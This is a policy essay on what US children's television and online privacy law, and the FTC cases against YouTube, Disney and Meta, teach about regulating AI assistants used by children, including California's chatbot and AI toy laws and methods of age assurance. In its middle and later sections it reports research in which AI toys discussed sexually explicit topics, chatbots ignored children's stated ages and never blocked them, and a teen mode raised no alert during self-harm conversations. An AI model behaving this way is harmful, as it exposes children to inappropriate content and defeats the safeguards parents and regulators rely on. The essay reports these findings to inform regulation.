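# What the regulation of children's television and websites teaches about governing AI assistants for children

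## How children's television and websites came to be regulated

The regulation of children's media covers what broadcasters, websites and apps may show children, sell them and learn about them. In the United States it rests mainly on two laws. The Children's Television Act of 1990 limits advertising in children's programs and requires the government to consider how well a station has served children's educational needs before renewing its license. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, known as COPPA, requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Both laws predate computer programs that can converse fluently with a child. Legislators in California, New York and elsewhere have started writing rules for such programs, and the two older laws provide decades of evidence about how companies respond when a government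 requires them to treat children differently from everyone else.

### Two agencies with different powers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the television law, and its power to do so comes from licensing. Stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so since 1927 broadcasters have needed federal permission to go on the air. Congress made it a condition that they serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In a notice reminding broadcasters of that duty, the FCC (2026) explained that the government gives one speaker a channel, excludes all others, and charges nothing for a resource that other companies buy for billions (a 2017 auction of former television frequencies raised $19.8 billion). In return, the station must serve its community. Newspapers, cable channels and streaming services have no such duty.

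The FCC was arguing for its own power in that notice, and it was pressing broadcasters hard at the time; a month earlier it had ordered ABC's stations to apply early for license renewal. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025), writes more about the limits on that power. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that any restriction on broadcast content must be narrowly tailored to a substantial government interest. The two agencies agree on the main point, that courts give the government more room to regulate broadcasting than print or online media. Courts do so because frequencies are scarce and because, as the Supreme Court added in 1978, broadcasts are so accessible to children.

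The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces COPPA. It can write rules that bind websites in advance, but anyone can launch a site or app without a license from it, and it typically acts after a violation by suing the company or settling with it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court had also declined to extend the broadcast exception to the internet, where making room for one speaker does not require silencing another. A law requiring websites to educate children would therefore have had a much weaker legal basis than the same requirement for television stations. Companies that make AI assistants are in the same position as websites. They use no public airwaves, so regulators who want something from them must offer something else in exchange.

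### Television, from petition to statute

The campaign for television rules began with a group of parents in Boston, who formed Action for Children's Television in 1968 under Peggy Charren, according to EBSCO's reference article *FTC Conducts Hearings on Ads Aimed at Children*. In 1970 the group petitioned the FCC to ban all commercials from children's programs, stop performers from mentioning brand names, and require every station to air at least 14 hours of children's programming a week, spread over three age groups.

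In its *Notice of Inquiry and Notice of Proposed Rule Making* (1971), the FCC reported more than 2,000 letters in favor of the proposals and about 20 against. Most of the 20 argued that parents should control what their children watch. Broadcasters, advertisers, and toy and candy makers filed longer objections, arguing that the proposals violated the First Amendment and that choosing programs was the station's job. They also doubted that anyone could define a "children's program" and warned that a ban on commercials would remove the money that paid for the programs. Anyone who proposes a rule for AI assistants should expect most of the same objections.

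The FCC did not act until 1974, when it issued a policy statement. *Food Advertising and Marketing Directed at Children and Adolescents in the US* reports that the statement capped commercials at 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 9.5 on weekends, required a clear separation between program and commercial, and ruled out host-selling, in which a program's own character or presenter sells a product during or next to the show. The FCC only urged broadcasters to improve their programming. In 1982, Education Week (1982) reported, Charren told the commissioners that *Captain Kangaroo*, the long-running CBS children's show, had vanished from 26 of the top 50 markets and aired at 5:30 in the morning in Phoenix. In 1984 the FCC dropped the advertising limits as part of a general loosening of broadcast rules.

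In the *Children's Television Act of 1990* (1990), the U.S. Congress made the FCC restore limits on advertising during children's programs. The caps were 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 on weekends, a minute more on weekends than the 1974 policy had allowed. Congress chose caps over the ban that the parents had wanted, and the Act's findings acknowledge that advertisers' money helps to provide children's programs. The Act also requires the FCC, when it reviews a station's license, to "consider the extent" to which the station has served children's educational needs, but it names no number of hours. That is milder than the account in Jewish Women's Archive's *Peggy Charren*, a biographical entry, which describes the Act as requiring stations to air educational programs or risk losing their licenses. The entry also credits Charren with seeing that the public-interest duty could serve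 as leverage. In 1996 the FCC set a guideline of three hours of educational programs a week, and it loosened the surrounding rules in *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* (2019).

### Websites, from 1998 to 2025

By the late 1990s, concern had shifted from what companies showed children to the information they collected from them. In 1998, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff surveyed 212 children's websites and found that 89 percent collected personal information, while few gave parents any control over it. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that October, and the FTC's rule implementing it took effect in April 2000.

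The FTC has revised the rule twice in ways that matter for AI assistants. The 2013 revision expanded "personal information" to include photographs, voice recordings, location and the persistent identifiers that let a company track a device from site to site. The 2025 revision added biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, required separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to most third parties, and barred companies from keeping the data indefinitely. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of it. Voice speakers and chatbots both reached the market in the twelve years between the two revisions.

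Outside the United States, Quebec has banned commercial advertising directed at children under 13 since 1980. The United Kingdom's Children's Code, which the data protection regulator has enforced since 2021, sets design standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the services are not aimed at them.

### Why lawmakers treat children separately

The FCC gave its reasons in 1971, writing that children's ideas are largely "not yet crystallized" and that children do not always have the experience to tell the real from the fanciful. These claims were closer to common sense than to research findings. Psychologists later studied the narrower questions of when children can tell an advertisement from a program and when they understand that it is meant to persuade them. In 2004, an American Psychological Association task force reviewed this research and concluded that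 children cannot consistently tell commercials from programs until about age four or five, and do not recognize the intent to persuade until about seven or eight.

Young children's inability to understand advertising is a strong reason to act but a weak guide to what to do. In 1978, according to EBSCO, FTC staff sought a ban on television advertising to children too young to understand it. The industry fought back, and Congress cut the FTC's authority over children's advertising in 1980. The FTC dropped the plan the next year, although the psychological evidence behind it held up better than the proposed ban.

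The age at which children can recognize advertising also depends on the medium. Moondore Ali, Mark Blades and colleagues (2009) showed invented web pages to 401 children in Britain and Indonesia and asked them to point to the advertisements. Six-year-olds found a quarter of them, eight-year-olds half, and ten- and twelve-year-olds about three-quarters, even though twelve-year-olds have understood television commercials for years. Television rules require a visible break between the program and the commercial, which web pages lack. A product recommendation in the middle of a conversation would probably be harder to spot than a television commercial or a web advertisement.

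The case for privacy rules rests instead on the claim that a child cannot judge what a company will do with an address or a photograph, now or in ten years. This is harder to test than whether a six-year-old can point to an advertisement. The two laws also differ on the objection that parents should be in charge. COPPA leaves the decision to parents, while the television law puts the duty on the station, on the theory that no parent can make a broadcaster air a program it has decided not to buy.

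### What an AI assistant does that a program or a website does not

An AI assistant is a program that converses by text or voice and is built on a large language model (software that has learned to produce language from enormous amounts of text). Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, homework tutors, and the newer voice speakers and talking toys. A companion chatbot, a term from California and New York law, can keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations.

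EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network that has surveyed children's internet use since 2006, distinguishes televisions and phones, which carry messages between people, from generative AI, which is itself a "communicative partner". This distinction involves four differences that matter to rule-makers.

In 1971, the FCC wanted to know what stations were showing children, so it picked a composite week and asked stations to list every children's program they aired in it, with the commercial time on each. No equivalent list exists for an AI assistant, because it writes new replies for each child. Two children who type the same question can get different replies, and nobody at the company has read either beforehand.

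Unlike a cartoon, an AI assistant responds to what a child types. This makes it useful for learning fractions, but it also means that the child keeps giving it information, some of it private. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a US survey, 57 percent of the children who use AI had asked it about their health or body.

Websites have stored data about children since the 1990s, but an AI assistant can bring up in April what a child confided in January. It can also present itself as a friend. Television hosts did this too, which is part of why host-selling worked and why the FCC objected to it, but they didn't know each viewer's name. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Open Problem* that persistent memory and "best friend" marketing together push children toward treating general-audience assistants as companions. This is a position paper that draws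 on other people's data, so it is better evidence that the mechanism is plausible than of how large the effect is.

Any assistant built on a language model will generate new text and respond to its user. But the company chooses whether the assistant remembers a child and whether it claims to be the child's friend, so a rule can forbid memory or claims of friendship without forbidding the product.

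### How many children use them

The 2026 surveys all show that use is widespread, but their figures differ, mostly because their questions did. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March and found that 86 percent use some form of AI and that 24 percent of all those surveyed use it daily. The 86 percent includes children who have only seen the AI summaries that appear automatically at the top of search results. A closer measure of AI assistant use is the 67 percent who have used a chatbot. During 2025, EU Kids Online asked 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries whether they had used generative AI in the past month, and 72 percent had, ranging from 40 percent in Ireland to more than 90 percent in Austria and the Czech Republic. A fuller release from the same network, EU Kids Online (2026), covers 19 countries and puts regular users at around two-thirds. *Younger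 phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a lower figure of 56 percent of children aged 8 to 17.

Children start using AI well below COPPA's age line of 13. In the US survey, 58 percent of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, and in Europe 45 percent of those aged 9 and 10 had used generative AI in the past month. They mostly use products that weren't made for children. Of the American children who use AI, 40 percent named ChatGPT as the one they use most, and 4 percent named an educational tool.

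Only a minority of children use AI for companionship so far. Ofcom found that 11 percent of British children had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Among American children who use AI, 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5 percent of all the American children surveyed would go to a chatbot first with such a problem, but 14 percent of those who often feel lonely would. Rule-makers should probably care more about that group than about the average child.

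### The order of the decisions

Someone drafting a rule has to decide first which assistants it covers, because the later duties apply only to those. The next decision is how companies should identify children, since a general-audience service cannot treat children differently until it knows or guesses which users they are. Then the drafter can settle what to require, such as educational value, and what to forbid or restrict in advertising, data collection and the way the assistant talks. After that, the drafter works out how outsiders will check compliance, and may have to rewrite any duty they cannot check. The drafter then sets the penalties and chooses who imposes them. Finally, the drafter decides how to prepare for evasion and withdrawal, because companies may drop their children's products or declare that they have no young users, and children may enter a false birth date.

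## Deciding which AI assistants the rule covers

In 1971 broadcasters told the FCC that nobody could define a children's program. Regulators have since used four tests to decide what counts as a children's service: whether its maker intended it for children, whether it looks and sounds like a product for children, whether the company knows that particular users are children, and whether children are likely to use it. The same AI assistant can be covered under one test and exempt under another, so a rule with sensible duties can still apply to almost nothing children use if it relies on the wrong test.

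### The tests for programs and websites

The FCC's advertising limits apply to programs produced and broadcast "primarily for an audience of children 12 years old and younger", but its educational programming rules count children up to 16. A comedy made for fifteen-year-olds can therefore count toward a station's educational record without being subject to the advertising limits. The word "primarily" also excludes family shows, however many children watch them. Still, the test is fairly easy to apply, because a program is finished before it airs and the station that buys it knows which audience it wants.

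A service can fall under COPPA in two ways, and the first is by being directed to children under 13. To decide whether it is, the FTC weighs the subject matter, visuals, animated characters, music, language, age of the models and advertising. It also considers evidence of who the audience is and whom the company meant to attract. Since the 2025 revision, the rule has explicitly listed marketing plans, user reviews and the ages of people on similar services as such evidence. No single factor is decisive. A service aimed mainly at children must treat every user as a child. A mixed-audience service, which is child-directed but "does not target children as its primary audience", may ask users their age first and apply the children's rules only to those under 13.

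Every other service is a general-audience service, and its operator has no duties under COPPA until the operator has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13.

*What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks* (Brandenburg and Vandris, 2026) describes the evidence in the FTC's 2025 lawsuit against the maker of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app. To show that the app was child-directed, the FTC cited marketing that called it a "Gen Alpha social networking app" (Gen Alpha is roughly people born after 2010) and replies telling parents that it was for users 12 and up. To show actual knowledge, it cited complaints about younger users and more than 116,000 users who had reported an age under 13. These are allegations, but a company's own files can prove allegations of this kind.

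Some of these factors, such as marketing and a cartoon face on the app, carry over easily to AI assistants. The content factors work less well because the user chooses what a general chatbot talks about. The same product can help an accountant and then produce children's content when a six-year-old asks for a story about a dinosaur.

The United Kingdom's Children's Code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children". The regulator reads "likely" as more probable than not, and says a service meant only for adults is covered if children are likely to access it anyway. Neither the owner's intentions nor its knowledge of particular users decides whether a service is covered. The test's weakness is that it would cover almost any popular AI assistant, because so many British children already use AI.

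### How YouTube and Disney dealt with the line

For years YouTube described itself as a general-audience site whose terms kept out children under 13. In 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that it had promoted itself to the toy makers Mattel and Hasbro as a top place to reach children, while telling an advertising firm that it had no viewers under 13. Since 2013 the COPPA rule has also covered a company that collects data from users of someone else's child-directed service, if the company knows the service is child-directed. The agencies treated each YouTube channel as a separate service, so they needed to show that YouTube knew a nursery-rhyme channel, for example, was for children, but not that it knew any viewer's age.

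YouTube settled and began requiring channel owners to mark their videos as "made for kids" or not. According to Brandenburg and Vandris, the children's label switches off comments, saving to playlists and targeted advertising. Since targeted advertising usually pays more, labeling a children's video honestly costs the channel owner money.

Disney's policy covered more than 1,250 YouTube channels and required staff to choose the label for a whole channel instead of for each video. The FTC alleged that from 2020 some children's videos were uploaded to channels marked as not made for kids and kept that default label. YouTube relied on the label, collected children's data and sold targeted advertising on those videos on Disney's behalf. Disney also ran targeted campaigns on mislabeled videos. The Justice Department's *Disney Agrees to $10M Civil Penalty and Injunction* reports a settlement that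 requires Disney to pay the penalty and set up a compliance program for YouTube. Because Disney settled, no court tested the allegations, but a default applied to a whole channel can mislabel individual videos even without bad faith.

AI assistants have the same problem, but worse. Some companion apps offer many characters, and several let users design their own. A label on the app would not describe any particular character, and a cartoon dragon that a user has just created has no label at all. Any rule that relies on labels should therefore require one for each character, and should not let the label alone decide whether the rule applies.

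The legal theory behind the 2019 YouTube case may prove more useful than the labels the case produced. Many toy makers pay a larger company to use its language model instead of building their own. If the larger company also collects what children say to the toy, then under that theory the rule would cover it as long as it knows its customer sells toys. That would probably be a good result, since the toy maker may be a small firm overseas and the model company is much easier for regulators to reach.

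### What the judge decided about Meta

The most detailed examination of actual knowledge came in June 2026, in a lawsuit by 29 state attorneys general against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Meta had not given parents notice or obtained their consent, which was hardly in doubt because Meta argued that it did not have to. She left open whether COPPA required it to, and sent both grounds on which the law could apply, including actual knowledge, to a trial then set for August. The headline of the Daily Journal's *Meta liable under federal child privacy law* (2026) therefore overstates the result, although the article's second paragraph reports that COPPA might not apply to Meta.

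Meta argued that Facebook and Instagram are not directed to children, pointing to its minimum age of 13 and to statistics showing that most users are adults. The states argued that at least portions of the platforms were aimed at children, and cited child-friendly design, deals with influencers whom children follow, and internal documents. One listed about five million monthly American web visitors under 13 and described Google's rival network as "way behind in this segment". Gonzalez Rogers called this kind of inquiry "a classic question of fact" and held that the evidence was sufficient for a trial. So a minimum age in the terms of service does not, on its own, get a company out of the case.

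COPPA does not define actual knowledge, so the judge took her standard from Supreme Court decisions in other fields. Under those decisions, a company must have more than hypothetical knowledge, but a court can infer knowledge from circumstances, and deliberately avoiding a fact counts as knowing it. The states then pointed to four groups of users they said Meta knew were children, and Meta responded to each.

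- Some users changed their birth date to one that made them under 13. An employee had called this "explicit knowledge". Meta replied that 70 percent of such accounts seemed to be involved in fraud, with the owners posing as children so that Meta would delete the evidence. The judge noted that this still left some accounts outside the fraud category.
- Human reviewers looked at photographs and suspended accounts that seemed to belong to children. Meta answered that it told reviewers to suspend whenever they were unsure.
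- Other accounts were linked to ones that Meta had already suspended as underage. Here Meta argued that links are only probable, and that a parent may link an account to a teenager's in order to supervise it.
- Finally there were accounts that Meta deleted after suspending them. In Meta's account this shows only that nobody appealed successfully.

She sent all four to trial. Twenty-six years after the COPPA rule took effect, a company that had suspended users as probable children could still plausibly argue that it did not know they were children. According to a 2020 internal memo, Meta had given enforcement against underage users a lower priority because knowing about them put compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing".

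These arguments would apply to AI assistants almost unchanged. A user who types "I'm in third grade" may be a third grader, a teacher trying out a lesson, or a novelist. Software may also process the message without any employee reading it, and COPPA does not specify whether a company knows what only its software has processed. If the company uses software to estimate age from the way people write, it can argue, as Meta did about linked accounts, that an estimate is only a probability, and this defense is stronger when the estimates are less accurate.

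One part of the order helps regulators. Meta had argued that COPPA does not limit what it does with data it collected before learning a user's age. Gonzalez Rogers found that reading untenable, since a company usually has to collect something before it can tell that a user is a child. A child may use an assistant with a memory for months before she mentions her age, and on the judge's reading the company cannot treat the earlier conversations as exempt.

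### How California defines a companion chatbot

Chatbot laws mostly define the software they cover by what it can do rather than by its audience. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, unless a bot is exempt, its purpose does not determine whether it meets this definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* finds California's definition slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law, which also refers to a chatbot's ability to keep a user's history and start conversations unprompted.

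The definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to cover the products that most children use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a legislative staff analysis, concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots because they speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats.

The statute then takes some products out again, through three exemptions:

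- bots "used only" for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that do not keep up a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions

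An earlier California Legislature analysis describes a version of the bill that excluded only customer service bots. According to a later analysis, amendments exempted smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some supporters over these and other changes.

Several children's products can fall outside the rule. A game character that urges a seven-year-old to come back tomorrow or buy more coins is exempt as long as its replies are limited to the game. A bedside speaker that answers one question at a time is also exempt, even if it belongs to a five-year-old who asks it about everything. The maker of a homework helper can claim that it is a productivity tool. AI search summaries probably don't meet the definition at all, since they don't maintain a relationship with users.

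Toys are a special case because California has since banned the ones that contain companion chatbots. The ban lasts until 2031. The California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* cites teddy bears that run on the same technology as chatbots such as Grok, and research in which AI toys talked at length about sexually explicit topics. The first draft of the ban, the California State Senate's *Toys* (2025), covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play by children of 12 or younger. A manufacturer might have avoided that ban by printing "13+" on the box. The enacted wording, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), covers products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16, which puts less weight on what the manufacturer intended and more on how it sells the toy.

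But the ban uses the 2025 law's definition of a companion chatbot, including its exemptions. A toy maker could remove the bear's memory and argue that it no longer sustains a relationship, or sell the bear as a bedtime speaker and claim the speaker exemption. The speaker argument looks weak, because a talking bear is likely to produce an emotional response in a four-year-old, and the exemption excludes devices that do that. The memory argument fits the wording better but is rather absurd in practice, because small children sustain relationships even with bears that cannot talk.

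Another weakness of the 2025 law, taken from COPPA, was that its extra duties toward minors applied only to a user "the operator knows is a minor". Olunrewaju notes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that most chatbot services set a minimum age of 13 and rely mainly on the age users declare at sign-up, so the extra duties would have protected few children who lied about their age. Eleven months later the legislature removed the knowledge requirement. Under the new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must either determine its users' ages by a method the law specifies or give every user the protections meant for children. If it chooses the second, it may lift the default limits only for people it actually knows to be adults, so it must treat a user of unknown age as a child.

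### Four products put through the tests

The table compares four products. The first is a talking bear for ages 3 to 7 that remembers the child who owns it. The second is a homework tutor, sold to schools for grades 4 to 12, that discusses only schoolwork. The third is a general chatbot with a minimum age of 13 and many younger users. The fourth is a companion app that has cartoon characters and is labeled 18+ by its owner. The television column applies the FCC's wording by analogy, since no one has used it on software.

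| Product | Television: made primarily for 12 and under | COPPA: directed to children | COPPA: actual knowledge | UK code: children likely to use it | California: companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking bear, ages 3 to 7 | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes, so banned as a toy until 2031; arguable if it has no memory |
| School homework tutor | No, most pupils are older | Probably, as a mixed-audience service | Yes, if the school supplies ages or grades | Probably | Probably not, while it sticks to schoolwork |
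| General chatbot | No | Probably not | Only for users it has identified | Yes | Yes |
| Cartoon companion app marked 18+ | No | Disputed | Rarely | Yes, if children get in | Yes |

Any sensible rule will cover the bear, but the tutor is harder to classify. California's 2026 law exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational use, but not schools, so whether it covers the tutor depends on whether the tutor counts as a companion chatbot. It probably does if the company gives it a name and a personality and has it regularly ask pupils about their weekends. A drafter might welcome that result because it would give the company a reason to leave the personality out.

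Whether the rule covers a general chatbot depends on which test it uses. Under the television test and COPPA, the company has almost no duties to a ten-year-old who typed a false birth date, while the UK code and California's definition cover the chatbot from the start. General chatbots also matter most, because children mostly use assistants that weren't made for them.

An age label should count for little, as the cartoon app shows. A court applying COPPA would weigh the label against the animation, the marketing and the evidence of who uses the app, and the Meta order suggests that the question could easily take years to reach trial. Under California's 2026 law, the owner cannot rely on the label. Even if the owner bars children, it must determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

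### A narrow definition or a broad one

A narrow definition would cover only apps sold as companions, such as Replika. It is clear, it leaves homework and search tools alone, and it puts the burden on the firms whose products look riskiest. But it depends on how a company describes its product, which the company can quickly change. It would also miss most of the children who talk to AI about their feelings, if they do so on the general chatbots that most of them use for everything else.

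The best argument against a broad definition is that its duties would reach assistants they weren't designed for. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that time limits and memory restrictions designed for companions would also apply to a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The legislature partly addressed this objection. In the enacted text, storing old conversations for a user of 16 or older does not count as memory so long as the company doesn't build a lasting profile from them. But TechNet was right about the time limits. The default limit of two hours a day stayed, and only a parent with a linked account can change it. From July 2027, a 17-year-old in California without such a parent will be limited to two hours a day with the assistant, even for schoolwork.

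The same problem is more serious for outright bans. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, saying it could amount to a total ban. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in its testimony against the toy ban, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), that an overly broad law would deny children useful technology. That objection has some force, since the ban makes no exception for toys that pass safety tests. California now uses the same definition for a disclosure law, a set of design limits and a ban, although a definition that works for requiring a notice is unlikely to be right for banning a product.

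*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the 2026 law, although its broad definition covers OpenAI's own chatbot. This is only modest evidence that the burden is tolerable, because OpenAI had helped write the ballot measure that the law builds on and can afford auditors. A group representing startups opposed the bill because of the cost of audits and risk assessments.

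The UK's wording also carries a constitutional risk in the United States. California borrowed it for a 2022 law on website design. NetChoice, a trade group, has challenged that law in court on free-speech grounds, and a federal judge has blocked it twice. One objection was that deciding whether children are likely to visit a site requires judging its content. A definition based on what software can do, such as remember a user or carry on a relationship, seems less vulnerable to that objection, though not immune.

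On balance, a broad definition is better, provided that the heavier duties depend on particular features. The rule would cover any assistant that children are likely to use, but most would need little more than a risk assessment and a plan for emergencies. Memory, unprompted messages and a persona that acts as a friend would each bring further duties, which a company could avoid by leaving the feature out. Products aimed at children, identified using the FTC's list of factors, would carry the full set of duties. Actual knowledge that a user is a child would also add duties, but the basic ones would apply without it.

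Exemptions need the most careful drafting. California's exemption for video games applies only to characters that "cannot discuss" certain topics, which anyone with a copy of the game can test. Its exemption for productivity tools applies to bots used "only" for certain purposes, but outsiders can't observe how people use a bot, and the company can describe that use as it likes. A drafter who has to exempt an industry should copy the wording for games.

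## Finding out which users are children

Television regulators never had to find out which viewers were children. A station couldn't see its audience, so the FCC applied its rules to programs, and every viewer of a cartoon got the same protection. COPPA takes the same approach to services aimed mainly at children. But adults use general chatbots too, so a company that wants to treat children differently there first has to find out which users are children.

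Methods for finding out which users are children are called age assurance. From loosest to strictest, a rule can accept no check, a typed birth date, an estimate based on behavior or a face, a signal from a parent's account or device, or an identity document. Stricter methods don't always have greater drawbacks. For example, a parent's signal requires nothing from most adults, while an estimate wrongly restricts some of them.

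### Typed birth dates

If a company doesn't check users' ages, adults lose nothing and the company collects no extra data, but children get whatever adults get. Asking for a birth date takes adults a few seconds and gives up almost no privacy, but it barely slows children down, because they can enter an earlier year. FTC staff have long advised sites to ask for the date neutrally and to set a cookie that stops a child from going back to change the answer. These measures only work on children who don't already know the minimum age.

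Asking users for their birth dates fails partly because parents help their children get around age limits. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011), an online survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14, found that 55 percent of the 12-year-olds had a Facebook account, although the site required users to be 13. Of the parents who knew that their child had joined too young, 68 percent had helped to create the account. Among those who helped an underage child, 90 percent knew that Facebook had a minimum age.

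Parents seem to have read the age limit as a maturity rating and decided that their own child was mature enough. When the researchers asked why the limit existed, only two parents mentioned privacy, the actual reason. Of the parents surveyed, 89 percent wanted an age limit and on average put it at nearly 15, but 78 percent could think of circumstances in which they would let their own child break one. Half would allow it only under supervision, and 54 percent would allow it for schoolwork. Facebook in 2011 was a way to keep up with relatives and classmates, so not every result carries over to AI assistants. The schoolwork exception does, because a parent who would let a child break an age limit for a school project has the same reason to allow it for an assistant that helps with homework.

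The paper recommends that lawmakers avoid age-based privacy rules altogether, which goes further than the survey supports. Facebook barred these parents' children from joining and gave the parents no honest way to consent, so their answers can't show how many would have lied if the site had offered supervised accounts for children.

### Why companies prefer not to know

A false birth date also benefits the company. As boyd and colleagues pointed out, when a child lies about their age at sign-up, a general-audience site avoids the actual knowledge that would trigger its duties under COPPA. Better age checks would give the site that knowledge. Checks that used selfies also carried a legal risk, because a selfie is personal information, and collecting one from a child without a parent's consent could break COPPA.

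Under its February 2026 COPPA enforcement policy statement, the FTC will not sue a general-audience or mixed-audience service for collecting personal information without parental consent if the service uses the information only to determine age. The service must delete the information promptly, protect it, describe the practice in its privacy policy, and share the information only with firms that promise in writing to do the same. It must also take reasonable steps to confirm that the method is likely to give "reasonably accurate results". The policy lasts until the FTC amends the COPPA rule or withdraws the statement.

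A footnote preserves the main disincentive to check ages. If a check identifies a user as 11, the company has actual knowledge that she is a child and must get her parents' consent or stop collecting her data, while a competitor that never checks can carry on as before. Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells age checks, was more hopeful in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*. She argued that the "actual knowledge" paradox may begin to resolve if the FTC writes its position into the rule. Resolving it would probably require a duty to check, because permission leaves the choice with the company.

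### What five chatbots did when a child gave her age

A child may tell a chatbot her age without being asked. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) examined whether chatbots could work out a user's age from conversation and what they did about it. The study ran 1,050 scripted conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, except that Google admitted those with a parent's consent and a supervised account.

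The researchers wrote prompts for imaginary users aged 5, 7, 9 and 11 and, for comparison, teenagers and adults. Some of the children's prompts gave the age outright, as in "i am in the 2nd grade", while others contained only clues, such as schoolwork, games or television shows. The spelling matched the age, so the five-year-old typed "i lik pepa pig". After each prompt, the script asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. Every conversation ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, to test whether the chatbot had cut the user off.

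When the child gave her age, the chatbots put her under 13 in 93 percent of their guesses in short conversations and 99 percent in longer ones. When she gave only hints, they were right 19 percent of the time after one hint and 42 percent after six. They also did worse with older children. After six hints, they recognized the five-year-old in 10 of 15 conversations and the eleven-year-old in 1 of 15.

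In the 720 conversations with a supposed child, the chatbot never blocked her. It suggested having a trusted adult around in two of them, but never mentioned parental consent.

The paper calls this pattern "willful ignorance". From hints alone, the chatbots identified teenagers and adults far more often than children, and were more willing to guess when the user seemed older. ChatGPT once accepted a 2020 birth date, concluded that the user was five, and one exchange later said sixteen. Meta AI wrote in a childish style to users whose ages it was still overestimating. The failure to block is well documented, but the makers' motive is less clear. A chatbot that assumes every user is an adult until told otherwise will also identify adults well and children badly, even if its maker never intended it to overlook children.

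Another limit of the study is that the researchers invented the prompts, because no collection of real children's chats existed. They also used the chatbots without logging in, so the results are weak evidence about systems that rely on account history.

The researchers showed that the companies could have done better. They gave Gemini 3 written instructions to keep a running estimate of the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. In short conversations, this version caught 59 of 60 children who gave their age. It cut off only 6 of 72 who dropped a single hint, and all six were five-year-olds. Blocking children who tell the truth about their age is therefore cheap and technically easy, and a rule can reasonably demand it. FTC guidance says only that a company "may" have actual knowledge when a child announces her age "under certain circumstances".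 A rule for AI assistants should count a stated age or grade as actual knowledge, whether or not an employee reads the message.

### Estimating age from behavior, faces and voices

Identifying children who lie about their age or never mention it requires a different method. OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT account holders in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model considers how long the account has existed, what time of day its owner is active, how usage changes over time, and the owner's stated age. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's updated help page, adds that the system also considers the topics a user often discusses and can overrule the birth date the user gave.

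Since August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has automatically moved anyone its system takes for a minor to a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. An adult moved by mistake can switch back by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

OpenAI is therefore looking for young users whom COPPA would let it overlook. But its system separates minors from adults, while COPPA's cutoff is age 13, so a nine-year-old whom the system correctly identifies as a minor apparently ends up in a product designed for teenagers. Detection doesn't guarantee protection either. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that when testers posed as teenagers, even an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder set off no alert to a parent.

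OpenAI's January announcement gives no error rate. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults, among about 100 million weekly users under 18. That would be about 12 million young people, though OpenAI says it keeps refining the model. The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who resented having to give up privacy to get out.

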